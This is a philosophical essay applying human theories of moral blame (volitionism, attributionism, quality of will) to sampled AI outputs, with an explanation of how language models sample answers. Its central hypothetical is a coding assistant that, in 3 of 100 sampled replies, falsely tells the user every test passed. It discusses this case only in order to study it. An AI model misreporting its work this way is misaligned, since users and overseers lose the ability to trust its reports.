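# Act-based and character-based theories of responsibility applied to sampled AI behavior

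## What is a sampled answer?

Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers mostly agree that a wrongdoer can deserve blame, but they disagree about what the blame is for. Act-focused theories tie it to a particular wrong act or choice, while character-based theories tie it to the settled trait that the act came from. A good many philosophers hold that blame depends on the attitude toward other people that the act shows. All of these theories began as accounts of human beings. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write reports and run software for people, and some of what they produce would earn a human author blame. They also produce it in an odd way, by picking each answer at random from a range of possible answers.

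In a hypothetical case, a coding assistant runs automatic tests on a piece of software, and one fails. The user asks how the run went. Someone then repeatedly restores the conversation to that point and asks again, until there are 100 answers, each from an identical conversation. The assistant reports the failure in 97 answers, and in the other 3 it says that every test passed.

A human engineer in the same position might see the failed test, want the release to go out on Friday, and write to her manager that every test passed. When he finds out, he won't need 99 more reports to think that she was willing, at least on this occasion, to deceive a colleague to meet a deadline. What she saw and wanted led to what she wrote, and if she had cared more about the people relying on her, she would probably have written something else.

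The line is harder to trace with the assistant. Suppose the user got one of the 3 false reports. Had the user asked again, with nothing changed, the answer would very likely have been accurate. One could conclude that the user had bad luck and that the false report reveals nothing about the system. Someone else might reply that somebody made a system that could give false reports. How strong either view is depends on what sampling an answer involves.

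### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "word" will do here for both. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, call these scores logits. They can be any real numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. A formula called the softmax converts them:

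pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of word i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, τ, leaves the scores unchanged when it is 1, and lower values shift probability towards the highest-scoring words. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature. Paying customers used to be able to set it too, but Google's newer Gemini models ignore a customer's setting, and sending one to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

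Jurafsky and Martin give an example that continues the phrase "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At temperature 1, the softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then draws one word at random with those probabilities, so it may well draw "the" although "all" scored higher. The software adds that word to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the longer text. If the software drew "all", the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77 at the next step. This repeats until the software draws a marker that ends the answer.

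The status report fits the same formula. Suppose the report depends on one word, either "failure" or "success", and every other word scores too low to matter. If "failure" scores 3.48 higher than "success", only that difference affects the probabilities, because adding the same amount to both scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. At temperature 1, the odds of "failure" are exp(3.48) to 1, or about 32.5 to 1, which gives "failure" a probability of about 97 percent and "success" about 3 percent.

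To make the draw, the software can generate a number between 0 and 1, write "failure" if the number falls below 0.97, and write "success" otherwise. That number doesn't depend on the tests, the user or the wording of the question. Changing it alone could flip the report, which is why the false report looks like bad luck. But the model computed the gap of 3.48 from this conversation, and would compute the same gap in each of the 100 copies. If the gap had been 10, a false report would have occurred about once in 22,000 draws.

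The count of 3 in 100 is a result of chance. If the true probability is 3 percent, a batch of 100 answers contains exactly three false reports less than a quarter of the time. About one batch in 21 contains none, so a careful tester could run the assistant 100 times and see nothing wrong. In the invented case, 3 percent is both the observed rate and the true probability, but an observer of a real system has only the counts and must estimate the probability from them.

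Real reports are also longer than one word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed from everything before it. Many different answers make the same false claim ("all green", "no problems found"), so the 3 percent is the total probability of every wording that a reader would count as a false report. The softmax assigns probabilities only to words, and people sort the answers into true and false afterwards. There need not be one decisive word. Many recent models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and the draw that leads to a false report may come hundreds of words earlier. Since each drawn word affects the next set of scores, a model that has written "success" will tend to continue in a way that fits it, and the user gets a fluent, detailed account of a clean run.

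### Taking the randomness out

The simplest way to remove the deliberate randomness is to choose the top-scoring word every time, a method engineers call greedy decoding. In the status-report example, this produces "failure" 100 times out of 100. The false report no longer appears, even though the model's scores have not changed. A milder method, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of words whose combined probability passes some threshold. If the threshold is 95 percent, "failure" passes it alone, so "success" never appears with this method either.

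Most services still sample because greedy text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, tends to be generic and repetitive. Unrestricted sampling has the opposite fault. Each odd word in the tail of the distribution is improbable, but there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to spoil sentences. Services therefore compromise between the two, most commonly by adjusting the temperature.

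*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) objects to greedy decoding on other grounds. It argues that a trained model gives a probability distribution over answers rather than a single fixed answer, so an evaluator who looks at one standard output per question will underestimate rare and dangerous ones. The paper's broader claim, that fixed outputs damage both reasoning and safety, is contentious, but this narrower point is hard to dispute. In the status report case, an evaluator who tested only the greedy answer would put the rate of false reports at zero, while users of the sampled version would get a false report about once in every 33.

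Even greedy decoding does not guarantee the same answer twice. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that handles many people's requests groups them into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums, so one user's scores shift very slightly with how busy the service is. This usually doesn't change the answer, but it can when two words have nearly equal scores. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe continues with "eggs" at 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499, and a tiny disturbance swaps the two.

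*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measures how much answers can vary at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged from there. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

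The differences can matter more than Queens versus New York City. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports a test of five commercially hosted models on eight tasks, with every model set to be deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percent across ten runs. Models that reason at length are especially prone to this variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a rounding difference in an early word can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Rounding differences are much too small to close a gap of 3.48, so they would hardly ever change the one-word status report, but they might change a long answer with many near-ties.

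Engineers can also keep the sampling and make it repeatable. An arithmetical procedure usually generates the "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that controls the rounding problem and lets a user fix the seed for each request, so that a sampled answer comes out the same on every run. Making answers repeatable this way slows the software by about 34 percent on average. With the right seed, someone could replay one of the 3 false status reports as often as they liked. The numbers are random in the sense that they have no connection with the content of the answer, but they still have causes.

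### What lies behind one answer

Several things contribute to a single false report, and people usually don't distinguish them when they talk about "the AI." One is the weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its scores. Training sets the weights, first by having the model predict the next word across a very large body of text, then by having it imitate good responses to instructions, and finally by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. Conversation doesn't change the weights, so all 100 copies of the status-report conversation use the same ones.

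An instance is the model as it runs in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this a virtual instance to distinguish it from the physical machines, which may change during a conversation and may serve many conversations at once. By this count, each of the 100 status reports came from a different instance. Three instances gave one false report each, and nothing of substance distinguished them from the other 97 until their answers were sampled.

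The output distribution is the full set of answers the model could give to the same input, each with its probability. It depends on both the weights and the input, so rewording the question or adding an instruction at the start of the conversation changes it. A persona is a stable profile of apparent beliefs, values and manner that a model takes on, such as the helpful assistant that most companies train their models to present. Beckmann and Butlin define personas as "stable, reidentifiable dispositional profiles" and allow that a model may play many passing characters too unstable to qualify. Philosophers disagree about which of these things, if any, could be the one that acts.

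A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Glass is fragile even when it is unbroken, and a person can be quick-tempered even on a calm day. In this minimal sense, the assistant has a disposition to misreport a failed test about 3 times in 100 when a conversation goes exactly as this one did. Calling that anything like a character trait is a much larger claim, because a character trait would also have to show itself in other conversations.

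Blame requires more than causing a bad result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgment that a person is morally responsible for something wrong or bad, and it distinguishes moral from merely causal responsibility. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not deserve blame if they had no reason to expect it. Similarly, a colleague of the engineer might misread the test log and send the manager the same false sentence in good faith. The manager may be annoyed with both, but he will resent only the engineer, who knew the sentence was false.

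The entry also describes the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it reflects morally important features of that person, such as what they value. Holding someone accountable means making demands of them and treating them worse when they fail to comply, which raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Someone who grew up in terrible circumstances might act in ways that reflect their values and still have a claim to gentler treatment. For the assistant, the first question is whether an act is attributable to it. A user can ask whether a false report reflects badly on the system, as the engineer's does on her, without supposing that a computer program could deserve resentment or punishment.

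## Is a person to blame only for wrongs they knowingly chose?

The engineer who wrote that every test had passed chose to deceive her manager. Her colleague sent the same sentence because he had misread the log and believed it was true. Most people would excuse him, but if they heard that he had glanced at the log for two seconds on his way to lunch, they would wonder whether he should have looked properly and whether that makes him to blame.

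Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, sorted theories of moral responsibility by how they would answer this question. Volitionists hold that a person is responsible for exactly what she chose, directly or indirectly. Attributionists hold that she is responsible for whatever reflects her own judgments and attitudes, including attitudes she never chose. Levy is a volitionist, and he thinks attributionists confuse bad people with blameworthy ones. By "responsible" he means that other people would be justified in resenting or admiring her for what she did. He separates this from whether they may also punish her or tell her what they think.

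### Choices made earlier

Levy illustrates the words "or indirectly" with a person who becomes a doctor without the skills she knows the work requires. When she harms a patient, she may be incapable of doing better, but she can't use her lack of skill as an excuse because she could have turned the job down. Philosophers call this tracing. If a person doesn't meet the conditions for blame when she acts, they look for an earlier moment that led to the act and at which she did meet them. They call the resulting blame derivative, as opposed to direct blame, which rests on the act itself.

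*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999) describes a man, Gus, who punches an old woman on the subway after a drug has destroyed his self-control. Gus is to blame for the punch if he is a novelist with writer's block who took the drug to find out what depravity feels like, but probably not if somebody drugged him against his will.

Choice also involves knowledge. Someone walking across a lawn crushes blades of grass and pushes air molecules about. Levy points out that she does not control any of this, because she doesn't know which blades she is crushing or how. So if responsibility requires control, it requires knowing what one is doing. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about whether a responsible person must also know that what she is doing is wrong.

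Strict volitionists say yes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, they hold that a person is to blame for misconduct only if she consciously believed that she was acting wrongly, all things considered, either when she did it or when she did some earlier thing to which the blame traces back. A belief she would affirm if asked is not enough if it wasn't in her mind at the time. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and, in his later work, Levy defend this view, and many writers use "volitionism" only for this view.

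### The regress argument

Zimmerman and Rosen derive the strict view from claims about excuses that most people already accept, although it looks like an invitation to thoughtlessness when stated baldly. A medical case illustrates their argument. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, mentions a doctor who does not know about a side effect described in a supplement to a medical journal. Suppose she goes ahead with the procedure, and the side effect injures a patient who should have had a different treatment.

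1. The doctor acted wrongly in ignorance, so she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. Nobody can simply decide what to know or believe. She is therefore to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for some earlier act or omission that caused it, such as leaving the supplement unread.
3. Blame for leaving it unread requires what blame for any act requires. Either she knew at the time that leaving it was wrong, or she did not know and is to blame for not knowing.
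4. If she did not know, the same reasoning applies to that ignorance, then to whatever caused it, and so on into her past.
5. The chain cannot go back for ever. It ends in blame only if it reaches something she did in full awareness that it was wrong. If it runs out first, she is to blame for nothing in it.

In FitzPatrick's version of the story, a nurse accidentally threw the supplement away before the doctor saw it. The doctor did nothing to cause her own ignorance, and hardly anyone would blame her. In a different version, the doctor saw the supplement on her desk, thought that she really ought to read it before she next operated because a patient could come to harm, and went home to watch the football. Her ignorance then traces back almost directly to a wrong she knowingly did, so she is also to blame for the injury. Zimmerman and Rosen do not object to resenting her.

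More often the truth lies somewhere between these stories. The supplement sat in a pile with forty others, she was busy, and it never occurred to her to read it. She knew in a general way that doctors should keep up with the journals, but she wasn't thinking about it that week, so a strict volitionist would say she left the supplement unread in ignorance. To blame her, the volitionist has to trace that ignorance to an earlier wrong she knowingly chose. Perhaps she had cancelled the hospital's reminder emails two years earlier. If she believed then that cancelling them was wrong and would leave her uninformed, she is to blame for the injury. More probably she just thought that she got too much email. The volitionist then has to look for a still earlier wrong that she knowingly chose, and there may not be one.

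Smith (1983), whose paper on culpable ignorance set off much of this debate, called an act like leaving the supplement unread a "benighting act", because it causes a person to act in ignorance later. Smith asked whether a doctor who is to blame for not reading the supplement is also to blame for the injury. She set out three classic answers: culpable ignorance is no excuse for the later act, a partial excuse, or a full one. The regress argument does not depend on which is right, because it concerns only what blame for the injury would require.

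The conclusion is that every blameworthy act is either a knowing wrong or the result of one. Rosen wrote in 2004 that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", meaning an act against one's own better judgment. Zimmerman calls this conclusion the origination thesis and defends it at length in his 2022 book, which opens with a tragedy to which many people have unwittingly contributed.

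### How much blame would be mistaken

Volitionists recognize that, on their view, much ordinary blame is mistaken if people seldom do wrong while consciously judging it to be wrong and their ignorance seldom traces back to such a moment. Robichaud (2025), in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, a review of Zimmerman's book of that name, reports that Zimmerman describes his view as "pretty radical". Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, applies the view to one of Rosen's examples, a surgeon who orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because she neglected to double-check the patient's chart. If she says that checking the chart never occurred to her, most people would take that as an admission of fault, but the strict view excuses her if it is true and her ignorance doesn't trace back to an earlier wrong she knowingly chose.

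Rosen extends the five steps from ignorance of facts to ignorance of morality, and nothing in them rules this out. A lord in ancient Sumer bought and sold slaves in a society where, as Rosen describes it, nobody objected to slavery on principle. He acted wrongly, but it would have taken a moral genius to see that, and Rosen thinks it unreasonable to blame him for not seeing it. Many readers will agree, but another of Rosen's examples is harder to accept. Bonnie elbows aside a parent waiting in the rain with two small children and takes their cab. Asked later, she says she knew she had no right to it and didn't much care. Rosen suggests that she too was ignorant, because she did not know how much other people's interests matter. If so, nearly everyone who does wrong without inner conflict acts in ignorance, and the regress applies to them.

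That step seems the weakest in the extended argument. Bonnie has told the parent that she saw the considerations against taking the cab and gave them little weight. To call this a gap in her knowledge, one must already believe that caring too little about people is a kind of factual error about what matters. If someone thinks that not caring is a fault in its own right, the argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

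By 2004 Rosen had also argued that nobody can tell when a wrongdoer has acted against his own better judgment, because it looks the same as changing his mind at the last moment. FitzPatrick illustrates such a change of mind with Eric Poehlman, a University of Vermont scientist who falsified data. Poehlman claimed in court that altering the figures had come to seem right to him because so many salaries in his laboratory depended on grants. If that was true, he did not act against his own judgment. The engineer could similarly have decided that releasing on time was best for everybody. A strict volitionist would then have to excuse her unless some earlier, knowing fault had led her to think so.

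FitzPatrick convincingly answers Rosen's doubt that we can recognise when someone knowingly does wrong. He often knows perfectly well, while eating his third helping of Belgian chocolate ice cream in a week, that he shouldn't be. People feel ashamed as they act, hide what they are doing, and sometimes admit afterwards that they knew better. This evidence is fallible, but it is as good as the evidence for most of what we believe about other minds. His answer doesn't refute Zimmerman's claim, however. Even if we can recognise knowing wrongs, they may be only a small part of the wrongs that people blame each other for.

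### Would a weaker awareness be enough?

One way to keep more of our ordinary judgments of blame is to accept that blame for a wrong done in ignorance must trace back to an act the person believed was wrong, but not to require that the belief was on their mind at the time. Ishtiyaque Haji imagines Tara, who drinks her third gin and tonic believing that getting drunk is wrong, though the belief isn't on her mind. Haji thinks she may still be to blame. His view implies the same about the busy doctor, who believed all along that doctors ought to read safety warnings.

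Zimmerman (1997) defends the stricter demand by arguing that a belief that a person does not have in mind plays no part in her reasons for acting, so she cannot be acting in defiance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the natural reply. Someone who decides to go to the park because she needs a break also believes that the park is pleasant and that her friends often meet there, and these beliefs can help explain her decision although she never spells them out. Zimmerman himself seems to allow an exception for people who deliberately do wrong out of routine or habit.

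Levy's objection is harder to answer. He argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could arrive at by explicit reasoning, and nobody can reason explicitly from a belief they don't have in mind at the time. Haji's supporters can reply that the expectation is still reasonable because Tara's belief would normally have come to mind in a bar. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether we judge the expectation from Tara's perspective at that moment or by what she is ordinarily able to do, and the same disagreement recurs throughout the rest of the debate.

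Other philosophers lower the standard for what the person must believe. Robichaud says that a driver can be to blame for a death caused by his failed brake lights if he thought it would be good to check them, even if he didn't think he was obliged to. Levy answers that when a person has good enough reason to go either way, trivial features of his surroundings will settle which way he goes, and it isn't fair to expect him to do something that depends on chance. Alexander Guerrero holds that a person who knows that she doesn't know whether a creature has serious moral status is to blame for killing it, unless she believes something morally weighty compels her, and he applies this to eating meat. His principle fits the doctor who suspects that the pile on her desk might contain something important and carries on anyway.

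None of these proposals helps with a person who had no inkling at all. In a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Randolph Clarke, a house burns down because a man forgot to turn off the stove. He had never forgotten before, and it had never occurred to him that he needed to be more careful. Many people would blame him, but they would have to base that blame on something other than what was on his mind.

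### "She should have known better"

FitzPatrick traces blame for ignorant wrongdoing to how the person came to be ignorant. His example is Mr. Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely believes that his treatment of poor families is permissible. Potter never acts against his own judgment, so the strict volitionist finds nothing to blame him for. FitzPatrick objects that Potter had a good education and lived for years among people who disagreed with him, but dismissed their views out of arrogance and self-indulgence. For FitzPatrick, ignorance is culpable if others could reasonably have expected the person to correct it, given his abilities and opportunities, and he failed to do so through akrasia or the culpable exercise of such vices. He accepts that Potter's blame for his business dealings derives from his blame for being ignorant, but denies that Potter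 is to blame only if he knew he was doing wrong when he dismissed the opposing views.

Levy replied that it is unreasonable to expect this of Potter. Given what Potter believed, the criticisms deserved dismissal, and since he does not regard his arrogance as a vice, he sees no reason to change. FitzPatrick's paper already contains a partial answer. As a businessman, Potter would never have based his view of the stock market on a single firm with a stake in the outcome. He knew what careful thinking required and did not apply it to his morals. That seems a fair ground for blaming him, but it applies only to people who have such knowledge. FitzPatrick concedes that if Potter had not grasped the general importance of testing his beliefs, we might have to look further into his past after all.

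Rudy raises a different problem. Rosen's surgeon may have no serious vice. She may be conscientious and simply have forgotten. George Sher's 2009 book *Who Knew?* discusses this sort of person. Alessandra leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school, which has never taken long. This time she has to sort out a case of misbehaviour and unfair punishment that takes hours, and when she returns the dog is unconscious. She bore the dog no ill will and had no reason to set an alarm beforehand, yet most people think she should have remembered.

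Sher explains this by saying that a person can be responsible for a wrong she did not recognise if she had evidence of it, her failure to recognise it fell below some standard that applied to her, and the failure came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her who she is. On this account, Alessandra's forgetting the dog is attributable to her because it came from her devotion to her children and her anxiety about conflict, which are part of who she is. A largely favourable review of *Who Knew* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the view Sher opposes the "searchlight view", on which a person is responsible only for what she is aware of doing.

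Devotion to one's children is not a fault, and Sher says explicitly that the traits need not be faults. He counts even the speed of a person's inferences and the workings of her brain among them. Critics including Levy and Angela Smith object that the fact that such traits caused Alessandra's lapse does not show anything in her that deserves blame. It is also unclear what it means to say that she *could* have remembered. Sher's test is whether she would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations. Nearly anyone would pass if the range were wide enough, and Alessandra would fail, and so be excused, if it were narrow.

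Rudy drops the reference to traits. He holds that the surgeon has enough control to be blamed if she has the capacity to remember the chart and a fair opportunity to use that capacity. She would lack that opportunity if, for instance, she were on her third twelve-hour shift in a row. This fits how people judge surgeons. Levy replies that remembering is something that happens to us, and we cannot reasonably expect a person to make it happen. But if that were right, nobody could be at fault for forgetting a child at a swimming pool, and most people will be more confident that such a person is at fault than that Levy's premise is true.

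Both sides have examined whether intuitions about cases of forgetting or inattention can be trusted. Levy has suggested that people see a bad outcome and wrongly infer that the person didn't care. Samuel Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that people's judgments in forgetting cases depend mostly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much she cared. This counts against Levy's explanation but doesn't show that the judgments are correct. A reviewer of Sher's book adds that the question "Is she responsible?" is ambiguous. People may say that a ferry pilot who daydreams and hits charted rocks is responsible because they think he should lose his licence, even if they don't resent him.

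### What volitionists require of an agent

Strict volitionism remains consistent despite these replies, but it is very hard to accept. The weaker forms are easier to accept. All forms share a core idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm.

John is to blame only if he had control, meaning that he chose to press the button or made an earlier choice that led to his pressing it. He must also have been aware of what he was doing under the relevant description. If he took the button for a light switch, he knew that he was pressing a button but not that he was throwing Mary to the floor. This awareness can fall short of knowledge. Rosen imagines Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar. Dorfman had no good grounds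 for believing it was arsenic, but it was, and he is as guilty as if he had been certain. Philosophers disagree about whether John must have foreseen a broken arm or just some injury, and about whether he must have believed that he could do otherwise. The strict volitionist also requires that John was thinking, as he pressed the button, that it was wrong to do so.

For a volitionist, whether John is to blame doesn't depend on what he is usually like. FitzPatrick and Sher appeal to vices and traits only to explain how a person can be to blame *without* awareness, and a volitionist doesn't need them when the person is aware. If John has been gentle all his life and presses the button once, out of a spite he never feels again, he is still to blame for Mary's arm. If he is a lifelong bully who honestly mistook the button for a light switch, he isn't to blame unless some earlier choice of his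 explains the mistake.

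## Can an act deserve blame for the attitude it shows?

When Mary learns that John mistook the button for a light switch, she will probably stop being angry with him, however much her arm hurts. If she learns that he wanted to see her fall, she will resent him, and she is unlikely to ask first whether he thought of the act as wrong. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, built an account of responsibility on reactions like hers. Someone who treads on his hand by accident while trying to help may hurt him as much as someone who does it out of contempt or malice, but he will feel a kind of resentment toward the second person that he won't feel toward the first. Likewise, he will be grateful to someone who meant to benefit him, but not to someone who did so unintentionally. These reactions respond to what philosophers call "quality of will", which is the good will, ill will or indifference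 toward others that an act shows.

Strawson was addressing an old dispute about determinism, the thesis that past events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including what people do. Those he called pessimists thought that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. Optimists replied that blame would still be useful for regulating behaviour. Strawson thought this was the wrong sort of reason for blaming anyone, and Mary doesn't resent John in order to improve him. People demand some goodwill from those they deal with, and they resent its absence. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone who injures somebody does so by accident, so it gives Mary no reason to stop caring whether John did.

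Someone who pleads "I didn't realise" or "I lost my balance" is telling the injured person that the injury was compatible with all the goodwill she could ask for. The manager can accept such a plea from the colleague who misread the test log and still expect honesty from him in future. A plea like "he's only a child" is instead a reason to stop making the usual demand for goodwill altogether. Strawson says that we then take an "objective attitude" toward the person, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. We may talk to him and even negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to quarrel with him.

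Strawson's list of attitudes that people resent includes indifference as well as malice. His account therefore conflicts with volitionism, because people seldom choose to be indifferent. Bonnie, who took the cab from the parent in the rain, did not decide that morning to care little about strangers. If the parent may resent her for that indifference alone, we need not trace it to an earlier, knowing wrong, and the regress argument does not apply.

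### Crediting an act and demanding better

In Gary Watson's terms, the parent may be attributing the act to Bonnie, holding her accountable for it, or both. Watson drew this distinction in 1996 in reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf had imagined JoJo, an evil dictator's son raised to be like his father. JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects, and he is happy to have the desire to do so. His acts fit his values, so he is responsible for them under a theory that holds people responsible for the acts that fit their values. Wolf objected that such a theory captures only a superficial kind of responsibility, like a defective tyre's responsibility for a crash. She thinks it may be unfair to blame JoJo, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

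Watson denies that attributing an act to someone's values is superficial. He discusses Peter van Inwagen's story of a colleague who claims not to believe in moral responsibility but, on finding that someone has stolen his books, calls it a shoddy thing to do. Van Inwagen thinks the colleague has contradicted himself, but Watson thinks he may not have. Someone can call the theft shoddy, and so criticize what the thief cares about, without thinking that the thief deserves hostility or a penalty. A penalty would be fair only if the thief had a reasonable opportunity to avoid breaking the standard. Watson can therefore attribute JoJo's cruelty to JoJo while agreeing with Wolf that his upbringing should moderate how others treat him for it.

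Watson counts both attributability and accountability as kinds of responsibility. Luvisotto agrees with him about beliefs, arguing in *Two faces of responsibility for beliefs* that attributability is genuine responsibility and does not reduce to accountability. Levy and the leading attributionists, T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, think there is only one kind, but Levy disagrees with the other two about what it requires.

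### Answering for what one never chose

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon ties responsibility to "judgment-sensitive" attitudes, which an ideally rational person would have when, and only when, she judged that there was sufficient reason for them. Contempt and political opinions are judgment-sensitive, but height is not, because no judgment would change it. Scanlon thinks that we can properly ask people to justify their judgment-sensitive attitudes, even those they did not choose, because these attitudes reflect their judgments.

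Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a similar view, which she calls answerability. (She is not the Smith who wrote about benighting acts.) On her account, a person is morally responsible for something if it is rationally connected to their judgments about what matters, so that others could in principle demand a justification of it, even if nobody is in a position to do so. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can only be asking for an explanation, but someone who asks "Why do you despise him?" may also be asking for a justification. A person who is answerable for an act or attitude is at fault only if it also violates a moral norm.

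In Smith's best-known example, she forgot a friend's birthday. She did not choose to forget, yet both she and her friend felt that she owed an apology. She explains that what we notice and remember generally reflects what we think is important. A friend whose birthday is forgotten may reasonably wonder whether the friendship still matters, and the apology reassures her that it does.

Levy replies that people also apologise to deny responsibility. A passenger who steps on someone's foot in a crowded subway and says "Sorry, I lost my balance" is explaining that he meant no harm. Smith is doing much the same when she tells her friend how busy she has been. Levy seems right about this example. If Smith was overworked and cares as much as ever, her lapse does not reflect her judgments, and by her own theory she isn't responsible for it. Her theory applies to a person who forgot *because* she had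 come to care less. That person's friend seems to have a real complaint, even though the person chose neither to forget nor to care less.

David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, describes a husband, George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, though they are her least favourite flowers and she drops heavy hints about what she would like. She is disappointed and eventually stops hinting. In another version, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs, because accountability makes a person liable to sanctions. Smith points out that Martha might equally well have lost her temper over the carnations, though George's character and conduct would have been the same. The affairs show something much worse about him than the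 carnations, which show that he pays little attention to her likes and dislikes. That difference explains her reactions without a second kind of responsibility.

Shoemaker's remaining kind, attributability, covers commitments that reflect who someone is but do not rest on reasons, such as a mother's love for a son who has become a serial killer. Smith suspects that such love does rest on reasons, such as a shared history, but admits she sees no way to settle the matter. Her better argument comes from how people use words like "coward". If we call Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital and then learn that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, we take the word back. The disorder explains much of Joe's behaviour, so if explaining behaviour were enough for responsibility, we would have no reason to take it back.

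### Huckleberry Finn

In her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Nomy Arpaly approaches the question of awareness through a case about praise. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Everyone around Huck has taught him that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. As Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him until he paddles off to turn Jim in. When two armed men stop him and ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck says he is white and lets them believe there is smallpox aboard so that they won't look. Afterwards he feels wretched, because he is sure he has done wrong.

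Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit. He protects Jim because he has come to see him as a person and a friend. That is an excellent reason, although Huck would never call it a moral one. She contrasts him with Ron, an extremist who sees nothing wrong with killing people in general but believes that killing a fellow Jew is a grave sin. Ron would like to kill Tamara, and he holds back only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron acts rightly and believes he is acting rightly, but he deserves little credit. So believing that one is doing right is neither necessary nor sufficient for credit. For Arpaly, a person earns credit by responding to whatever makes the act right.

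Huck seems to be stopped by a reluctance to betray Jim in particular, which comes from what he has learned about Jim. This is Arpaly's answer to the objection that Huck simply lost his nerve, as a squeamish surgeon might fail to go through with an amputation, and that it was luck that his weakness did some good. The answer depends on how one reads the novel. If any unpleasant task would have defeated Huck, the objection stands.

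Huck's case counts against strict volitionists more than against other volitionists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes awareness that an act is wrong from awareness of the features that make it wrong, such as the pain it will cause. A similar distinction applies to right acts. Huck doesn't know that protecting Jim is right, but he knows that he is protecting Jim, and he does it on purpose. A volitionist who requires only a choice and awareness of the features that make the act right can give him full credit. Extending the argument from praise to blame takes a further step, because some philosophers, including Wolf, doubt that the two require the same abilities. If both do, a person who does wrong while believing it right can be to blame for what moved him.

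### The will at the moment of acting

Huck lied to the two men in a minute or so. One could praise him for what moved him during that minute, or for being a kind-hearted boy. People who write about quality of will often don't distinguish these two kinds of praise. Similarly, blaming someone for what moved them to act on one occasion is different from blaming them for their character.

Andrew Khoury ties blame to the will at the moment of acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that only the moral quality of a person's "willings", not the outcomes, can make them blameworthy. Suppose John presses the button out of spite, but somebody has unplugged the treadmill and Mary keeps her footing. On Khoury's view, John is exactly as blameworthy as if she had broken her arm. If the unplugged treadmill doesn't change the moral quality of his willing, his conduct last year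 doesn't seem to change it either.

Some attributionists write as if we blame people for something more lasting. Robert Adams argued that a man's evil beliefs make him a fitting object of reproach, however he came by them, because they are "part of who he is, morally". Scanlon notes that if someone's acts consistently express indifference to suffering, we can conclude that she is callous. Smith gives traits a smaller role. Suppose a woman feels contempt for nonwhite people and refuses to hire Black applicants. If we agree that she is responsible for the contempt and the refusal, it would make little sense to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism, because "racist" is a judgment on attitudes she already answers for.

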